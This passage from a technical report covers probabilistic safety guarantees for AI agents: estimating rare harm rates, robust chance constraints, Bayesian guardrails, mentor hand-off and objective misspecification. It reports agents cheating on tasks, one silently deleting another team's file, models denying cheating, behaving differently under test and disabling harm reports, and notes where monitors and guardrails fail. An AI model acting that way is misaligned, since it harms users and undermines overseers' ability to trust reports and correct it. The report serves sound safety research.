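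That lower bound proves that the model breaks a limit of one in a million for this request, but it can't show that the model meets a limit of 0.1%, because the search may have missed most of the harmful answers. To certify that the model meets a limit, the company needs an upper bound, which Nazeri and colleagues get from ordinary sampling.

| Method | Smallest probability reached | Error | Main assumption |
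| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angell and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000, with 500 samples | Similar to direct sampling with 10 to 20 times as many samples | The unsafe copy does the same kinds of harm as the original |
| Wu and Hilton | 1 in a billion | Many estimates of zero before adjustment | Each input word is random and independent of the others |
| Parulekar and Liu | 1 in a billion | Little bias overall, but some estimates far too low | A fitted distribution describes rare activations |
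| Jones and colleagues | The worst query in 90,000 | Within a factor of ten in 72% of forecasts | The trend continues and the queries don't change |
| Lin and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Ignored runs are harmless |
| Nazeri and colleagues | 4 × 10⁻³⁴ (lower bound) | Never above the true value | The harm detector is right |

Most of these methods also depend on a judge that recognizes harm. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the estimated risk will be about half the true risk, however many samples the testers use. For the file store, a script that tries to restore the records is a much better judge than a language model reading a transcript.

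### How often current agents misbehave

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, including a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one recorded case, which closely resembles the file store, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report it.

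The lowest rate, 0.8%, is eight times a limit of 0.1% and 8,000 times a limit of one in a million. But an agent may rarely meet situations like those in the test. The last two columns show how common these situations could be before the agent exceeded each limit, assuming that it cheats only in such situations and that every instance of cheating counts as the forbidden event.

| Model | Cheating rate | Most allowed at ε = 0.1% | Most allowed at ε = one in a million |
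| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 task in 8 | 1 task in 8,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1 task in 80 | 1 task in 80,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1 task in 628 | 1 task in 628,000 |

Nobody can calculate the missing number from the test alone. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to measure cheating and weighted them equally, whereas a company's mix of tasks depends on what its customers request. Some real tasks may also include temptations that no scenario does. Most cheating doesn't destroy a protected record, so the rate of the forbidden event could be much lower than the cheating rate. It could also be higher if the agent often destroys records by mistake.

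Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an agent meets a strict limit. Testers ran each variant of a scenario five times, but repeating a variant gives little information about other situations. If 25 scenarios were a random sample of real tasks and an agent behaved well in all of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of tasks that make it cheat would still be 11%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how often five slightly older models tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and the lowest rate was 7.8%. The models didn't always admit cheating when researchers asked. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats such rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

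Records of real incidents can show that a behavior occurs outside designed tests, but not how often. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Nobody knows how many runs these cases came from or how many similar cases went unreported.

To estimate how often its own agent loses records, the company can draw tasks at random from its customers' requests, run the complete agent on copies of their stores and count the lost records. If serious losses occur mostly on one rare type of store, such as stores with a faulty index, the company can test that type more heavily and weight the results by how often it occurs. The company has to measure that frequency in its customers' stores, and the frequency changes as the mix of customers changes.

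## What the guarantee is worth when the model of the world is wrong

Misspecification is a difference between the world a guarantee assumes and the world the agent acts in. For example, a company can test its agent on last month's requests, but the agent will handle next month's requests, which may be different.

A single number can bound its effect. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Let P̂ be the distribution over runs that the company assumed, P the true distribution and η the distance between them. Since η covers every event, it covers the forbidden one:

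P(forbidden event) ≤ P̂(forbidden event) + η ≤ ε + η.

If the limit ε is one in a million and η is 0.1%, the true risk may be as high as 0.1001%, about a thousand times the limit. Lowering ε barely helps, because the risk could still be 0.1% even with ε = 0.

Errors also add up over a run. If the model's probabilities are off by at most η at each step, the total error over T steps is at most Tη, which is why imperfect predicates hurt Baheri and Wei's shield so much. Keeping the total error of a 100-step run within one in a million would require each step to be accurate to within one in 100 million.

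Data alone can't establish such accuracy. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event that happens once in a million runs, the company needs about three million runs, as many as it would need to test the agent directly. A model can support a stricter limit than direct testing only if it is backed by something other than data, such as a proof about the file system's code.

The bound is often far too pessimistic, though. Plan B loses a record in 5% of runs on stores with a faulty index. If the share of such stores rises from 1% to 5%, η is 4% and the bound allows a risk of up to 4.05%. The actual risk is 0.25%, which is still over the 0.1% limit. An engineer can calculate the actual risk if they know what changed, but has to assume 4.05% if they know only the size of the change.

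### Different errors need different remedies

The faulty indexes are an example of changed circumstances, and fresh data will eventually reveal them. An adversary is harder to deal with, because somebody who knows about the fault can send the agent only faulty stores, which raises the risk to 5% in every run. The old frequency of 1% is then irrelevant, and the company has to plan for the worst store a stranger could submit.

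An outcome omitted from the model has a probability of zero there, so more simulated runs won't reveal it. For example, the model might omit the loss of backups because it leaves out a storage supplier's rule that erases the backups of any store that shrinks quickly.

If the definition of harm is wrong, the guarantee can be worthless even when η is zero. For example, if the list of protected records leaves out signed contracts, the company may know the exact probability of losing a listed record while still destroying contracts every week.

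Finally, the agent may behave differently when tested. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio, a machine learning researcher, calls this the most concerning weakness of current safety tests. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and an agent destroys a record in 1% of the runs it believes are real but mistakes only one test in 1,000 for a real run. Tests would show a loss rate of 0.001%, a hundredth of the limit, while the true rate would be 1%, ten times the limit. More tests of the same kind would only make the company more confident in the wrong number. A shield that is safe with every possible controller avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent behaved in tests.

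### Guarding against a whole set of distributions

Instead of trusting one distribution, a planner can require the limit to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set A:

the highest value of P(forbidden event), over all P in A, must be at most ε.

Rahimian and Mehrotra's review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) places this approach between two older ones. If A contains only the true distribution, the requirement is an ordinary chance constraint. If A contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, the planner has to avoid the forbidden event in every possible outcome.

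A moment set contains all distributions with a given mean and variance. Suppose the slowest protected record takes 4 hours to restore on average, with a standard deviation of 1 hour, and the maximum allowed is 24 hours. That maximum is 20 standard deviations above the mean, so Cantelli's inequality caps the probability of exceeding it at 1/(1 + 20²), or 0.25%. The agent therefore fails a 0.1% limit, even though such a delay would practically never happen if restore times were normally distributed. If the company also knows that the distribution has a single peak, the cap falls to 0.11%. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (2021) describes the same effect in a power grid with two wind farms, where assuming a single peak made the robust plan consistently cheaper.

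A divergence set contains the distributions that are close to an estimated one, P̂, by some statistical measure. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(P/P̂) over outcomes drawn from P. It is infinite if P allows an outcome that P̂ rules out, so no distribution in a KL set allows such an outcome, however large the set is.

A Wasserstein set limits how far probability can be moved from one outcome to another, measured as the amount moved times the distance. It can therefore include outcomes that never appeared in the data. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2018) shows that when this limit, called the radius, is θ, the ε share of cases closest to failure must be on average at least θ/ε away from it, with cases that have already failed counting as zero.

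For the file store, suppose distance is measured in hours of restoration time and θ is 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds. If ε is 0.1%, the slowest 0.1% of runs must average 10 hours below the limit. If ε is one in a million, the slowest millionth of runs must average 10,000 hours below it, which is impossible when the limit is 24 hours. The required margin grows as ε shrinks because an error that is tiny when averaged over all runs can be large in the slowest few, and a small ε concerns only those runs.

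Wasserstein sets usually lead to less cautious decisions than moment sets when data are plentiful, but they are harder to compute with. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an exact method that requires a search over yes-or-no variables. It also shows that two popular approximations, CVaR and the union bound, can perform poorly.

### How the permitted estimate shrinks

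Suppose the company estimates the loss rate from n logged runs and puts a KL set around the estimate. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives a standard formula for the radius. With two outcomes (loss or no loss) and 95% confidence, it comes to 3.84/(2n). For ε = 0.1%, the highest estimate that keeps the whole set within the limit is:

| Logged runs | Radius | Highest permitted estimate | Losses in the logs |
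| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.0000192 | 0.082% | 81 |
| 10,000 | 0.000192 | 0.050% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.00192 | 0.006% | less than 1 |

With 10,000 runs, the agent's estimated risk must be no more than half the limit. With 1,000 runs, the agent can pass only if the logs contain no losses. The estimate is then zero, so every distribution in the KL set also gives a loss zero probability. The company would certify a risk of zero, even though an exact calculation for 1,000 runs without a loss allows a risk of up to 0.3%.

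Other distances shrink the permitted estimate differently. With a total variation set, it is ε − η, which reaches zero when η equals ε. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) recommends limiting the likelihood ratio. If no event is more than M times as likely under the true distribution as under the assumed one, the permitted estimate is ε/M, which is never zero.

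A comparison of five distances used 25 normal distributions with different means and spreads. For each distance, it sought the central distribution that allowed the smallest set covering all 25. At ε = 1%, the likelihood-ratio set permitted an estimate of up to 0.49%. The chi-squared set permitted up to 0.03%, and the other three, including total variation and KL, permitted only an estimate of zero. Part of the likelihood-ratio set's advantage arises because its central distribution had to be wider than any of the 25, so the assumed distribution already included some of the caution. An operator can combine the rule with the scenario approach by drawing scenarios from the assumed distribution and certifying a limit of ε/M instead of ε, which takes roughly M times as many scenarios.

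The size of the set is the weak point of all these methods. The formula with 3.84 covers only the error from having a limited number of runs, not any change after the logs end. According to *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, theoretical formulas for the Wasserstein radius are conservative, so practitioners choose it by testing on held-out data. Holding out whole months, or whole customers as with the sampled scenarios, gives a better idea of how much conditions can change. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) combines several data sources, each with its own type of set. The set would still not cover a change larger than any in the records, or an adversary who studies the agent.

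### A bound from competing theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before any data. Theories that predict the data well gain probability, and the updated probability is called the posterior. A guardrail rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

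Here is an example with three theories about deleting a file after a backup check. The last column gives the posterior after 59 deletions without a loss.

| Theory | Risk per deletion | Prior | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 0% | 90% | 91.1% |
| Small fault | 0.05% | 9% | 8.8% |
| Serious fault | 5% | 1% | 0.049% |

The risk of a deletion, averaged over the prior, is 0.0545%. A guardrail with a 0.1% limit that used this average would let the agent delete files immediately, even though there is a 1% chance that the true risk is 5%.

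The cautious guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. It then estimates an action's risk as the highest risk that any of the kept theories gives. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true risk for any action.

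The proof uses the fact that when the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior probability doesn't rise on average. A nonnegative quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This keeps the posterior above α, so the guardrail never drops the true theory.

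In the example, suppose δ is 5% and α is just under 0.05%, so that the guarantee holds even if the true theory has a prior of only 1%. The guardrail blocks deletions until 59 have gone well, so the company has to do those on copies. The guardrail then stops considering the serious fault, and the highest remaining risk is 0.05%. If the serious fault were real, there would be only a 4.8% chance of all 59 deletions going well, which is within δ.

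The data don't have to be independent, so the theorem also covers an agent that chooses its actions in response to earlier results. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove that a simpler rule works once there are enough data. This rule uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

They tested the guardrails in a game with ten possible actions, in which an agent earns rewards but dies if a reward is too high. Ten unknown yes-or-no values determine the average rewards, so there are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with a small α prevented most deaths but blocked nearly every action, so the agent earned little. With a medium α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, and was sometimes worse on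 both deaths and reward. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that were 50% likely to kill the agent. A guarantee with δ = 5% would require an α below 0.005%, which is well within the range where an agent does very little.

Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10% risk per step, because 25 steps at that risk carry a 93% chance of death.

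### When the truth is not on the list

The theorem requires the true theory to have some prior weight. If deletions destroy records only when the recycle folder is full, and none of the three theories includes the recycle folder, the guarantee doesn't apply.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the theorem, argues that checking this condition is as hard as the original safety problem, because it means checking that the system's model of the world is adequate. The post slightly overstates the problem when it claims that nothing is left of the guarantee if the condition fails. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence.

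But the closest theory overall can be badly wrong about rare harm. Suppose the true risk is one in a million and a theory's estimate is one in a billion. The divergence between them is about 0.000006 per run, so the evidence would typically take roughly half a million runs to favor the truth by 20 to 1. A theory with this mistake could easily still be the closest overall if it predicted file sizes slightly better than the others.

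Adding more theories makes it more likely that the truth is on the list, but it also makes the guardrail more cautious. For example, the theory that deletions are safe until next Tuesday and always destroy a record after that fits all the data so far, and so does a similar theory about the following Tuesday. If such theories have enough prior weight, the agent can never delete anything. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behavior.

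Computation is another open problem. A realistic theory of a file store, its users and its suppliers is too large to write down, and the guardrail has to search for the most worrying plausible theory before every action. The proposed solution is to train neural networks to approximate the posterior. Bengio notes that more computing power would then make the bounds more accurate, whereas in most accounts of AI catastrophe it increases the danger. But neural networks make mistakes, and an agent that searches for high-reward plans may find the ones whose risk the network underestimates.

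The agent may also interfere with the records of harm. As long as the logs are accurate, the theory "this action causes harm" and the theory "this action causes a harm report" predict the same data. If the agent disables the reporting, the data start to favor the second theory, and the guardrail may treat an action as harmless when its harm goes unreported. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering itself as harm, so that the guardrail can block the first attempt while both theories are still on its list of plausible theories.

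### Handing control to a mentor

Michael Cohen, a coauthor of that theorem, has since proposed an agent that needs no definition of harm. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give the agent one or more mentors, which are people or trusted programs that can act in its place. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. After a long period of good rewards, the agent expects that a new scheme could improve its rewards only slightly but might bring a reward of −L.

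When something happens for the first time, past data can't rule out theories in which every later reward is −L. This lowers the agent's prediction of its future reward, and a mentor takes over if the prediction falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L from now on, its predicted average reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)q, so it defers to the mentor whenever q is at least 2/(L + 1). For L = 1,999, this threshold is 0.1%. Choosing L is therefore much like setting a risk limit for hazards nobody has specified.

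Ebtekar and Cohen prove that for any event a program can recognize, a large enough L ensures that the agent never triggers the event on its own initiative before a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event. If that program is 100 bits long, L has to be above 10³⁰ times an unknown constant. Even ignoring the constant, the agent would defer whenever it gave disaster a probability above about 2 in 10³⁰. The guarantee is therefore useful for events with very short descriptions, and "a protected record is gone" has one only if the agent's data already include a reliable signal for it.

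They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that the share of steps in which mentors act approaches zero, though slowly. If the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, the schedule in the proof still has mentors exploring for it about a quarter of the time after a billion steps.

The guarantee holds only if the agent's prior gives the true environment some weight, as with the Bayesian guardrail, and the mentors are safe in whatever situation they inherit. The agent can't be computed exactly, and nobody has tested an approximation. It treats good surprises like bad ones, so it may never achieve anything its mentors couldn't. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

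### Guarantees with a known model error

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) assumes that the agent's model is wrong by a limited amount. The agent makes decisions such as setting tax rates, and it aims to maximize the total satisfaction people report over time, with later satisfaction counting for less. The paper proves that an almost optimal policy exists if the KL divergence between the true world and the model is small enough for every state and action.

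The model has to be extremely accurate. If the agent looks about ten steps ahead and has to come within a tenth of the possible range of satisfaction, the formula requires a divergence below about one in eight million, which corresponds to a total variation distance of at most 0.025%. If the agent looks 100 steps ahead, the distance must be 100 times smaller.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that anyone can build such a model, so they also propose a safeguard for any agent. For each action, it estimates how well society could do afterwards under the best possible policy, and blocks the action unless the estimate exceeds a minimum by a safety margin. The margin grows with the model's error. If the agent looks ten steps ahead and the model's error could exceed about 4.5%, the margin is so large that no action can pass, even with the lowest minimum. This failure is usually better than approving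 actions that should be blocked.

The minimum applies to average satisfaction, so this isn't quite a chance constraint. If satisfaction ranges from 0 to 100 and the minimum is 80, an action with a 15% chance of ruin (0) and an 85% chance of 100 passes, because its average is 85. To limit the chance of ruin itself, a company would have to apply the same method to that probability.

| Proposal | What has to be true | What happens in doubt |
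| --- | --- | --- |
| Bengio and colleagues | The true theory has enough prior weight | The guardrail blocks the action |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | The true environment has prior weight and the mentors are safe | A mentor acts |
| Berdoz and Wattenhofer | The model's error is below a known limit everywhere | The safeguard blocks the action |

Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that measuring the model's error exactly requires knowing the true world. They suggest a conservative estimate instead, which brings back the problem of choosing the size of an ambiguity set.

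### Does optimizing a wrong objective lead to catastrophe?

The errors in the model of the world discussed so far have been accidental. An optimizing agent makes errors worse by looking for places where its objective differs from what its designers want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, because people can't describe their preferences completely enough.

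An agent's performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two levels. The higher level is the performance of a policy built without any knowledge of the world, such as a robot with random settings that falls over and lies still, which is useless but mostly harmless. The lower level is the performance of a very capable agent with a random objective, which would rearrange the world in ways that almost nobody wants.

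Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that an objective must contain to stay above the threshold. The minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as good outcomes become rarer among all possible outcomes. The second depends on attainability, which is the average probability that a capable agent could bring an outcome about if it tried. It equals 1 divided by the highest attainability of any outcome. This factor matters because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will turn out to be possible, so they have to describe a great many.

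If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best outcome, and a random objective scores about 0.01, the first factor is 2.3 bits. If the attainability is one in a billion, the objective then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A million human judgments about which of two answers is better contain at most a million bits, which is far too few. But language models also learn about human preferences from an enormous amount of text, and nobody knows how many relevant bits that adds. Marklund and colleagues get much larger figures, millions or billions of terabytes, because they assume that specifying one complete outcome may take terabytes.

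The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An agent that learned it was bad to destroy one customer's records would know nothing about whether destroying another customer's was bad. This is unrealistic, and Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that have the same value. They argue that the requirement can remain just as large if similar outcomes are possible in the same circumstances. But if one group is "every protected record survives" and a capable agent can nearly always achieve that, the attainability is close to 1 and the requirement drops to about 2.3 bits. The result is therefore much more worrying for an agent with broad goals in an open world than for one that cleans file stores.

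The agent in the theorem also knows its environment and finds the best policy exactly. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, so a deployed system may not be pursuing a fixed objective. Their result is a good reason to doubt that a reasonable-looking objective is safe however capable the agent is, but it doesn't show how capable an agent has to be before the objective becomes dangerous.

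### When the definition of harm is itself wrong

A chance constraint also contains a description of what people want, so the same problem can affect the limit. The true probability of harm is at most

P(harm that the definition covers) + P(harm that it leaves out),

and ε limits only the first term. Suppose an old agent destroys listed records in 0.1% of runs and unlisted contracts in 0.001%. The gap in the definition looks unimportant. A new agent then discovers that deleting contracts frees a lot of space, and does so in 20% of runs while never touching a listed record. Its measured risk has fallen from 0.1% to zero.

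The limit still helps if the definition is too broad, because the agent then avoids the real harm along with some harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping several interpretations of a safety rule and treating them like competing theories. If it is unclear whether "record" includes contracts, the guardrail uses the stricter reading until there is evidence against that reading. This works only for interpretations that somebody has thought of.

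Conformal Policy Control caps the likelihood ratio between the new policy and a trusted one, and such a cap also protects against harms nobody has defined. Suppose the environment is unchanged and no complete run is more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy had a 0.001% probability of destroying contracts, that probability rises to at most 0.01%, even if nobody has told the agent that contracts matter.

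The type of limit matters here. Developers commonly keep a new policy close to an old one by penalizing the KL divergence between them. Because KL divergence is an average, even a divergence of 1 allows the probability of a rare event to rise from 0.001% to about 12%.

### Fallbacks, monitoring and limits on capability

Since no guarantee covers every error, an operator needs precautions that work when the estimates are wrong. A good fallback action doesn't rely on the model that is in doubt. For example, the file-cleaning agent could move files to an archive that keeps everything for 90 days and that the agent has no permission to empty. This protects signed contracts as well as listed records, even if nobody has realized that contracts matter, as long as someone notices they are missing within 90 days. The company pays for extra storage and frees less space immediately.

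Monitoring works best when it tracks the causes of harm. Suppose the share of stores with a faulty index rises from 1% to 5%. An alarm that goes off whenever at least four of the last 100 stores have the fault has a 74% chance of going off after 100 stores at the new rate, and a 2% chance after 100 stores at the old rate. Counting lost records would reveal the change much more slowly, because 1,000 runs would contain only 2.5 losses on average, compared with 0.5 before. The alarm should switch the agent to its fallback until the company has recalibrated.

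Monitoring doesn't help with a catastrophe that gives no warning, or with an adversary who prepares quietly and attacks once. It also requires someone to know what to watch. Checking for unlisted tool results, as with the shield, helps only if an unlisted outcome produces a visible sign before it causes damage.

Limits on what an agent can do depend least on having an accurate model of the world. An agent that can write to only one store per run can't destroy a second one in that run, whatever it intends and however wrong its risk estimates are. The limit has to be enforced by software that the agent can't change. The limit reduces how much harm one run can do, but the company still needs ε to control how often harm happens.

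Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited capability can be useful as well as safer. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer provides, an agent with some objective and some level of optimization will do better than a policy chosen without any information. The theorem doesn't show how to find that level, so in practice developers would have to increase capability in stages, which has the same drawbacks as staged deployment.

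Limiting an agent may prevent it from doing the most valuable work, so Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective continually, with the agent asking people about outcomes it is unsure of. They have no theorem for this yet. For the file store, the agent could ask before deleting any kind of document it hasn't deleted before. One question about contracts would then have closed the gap in the definition, if the person who answered knew that the contracts were the only copies.
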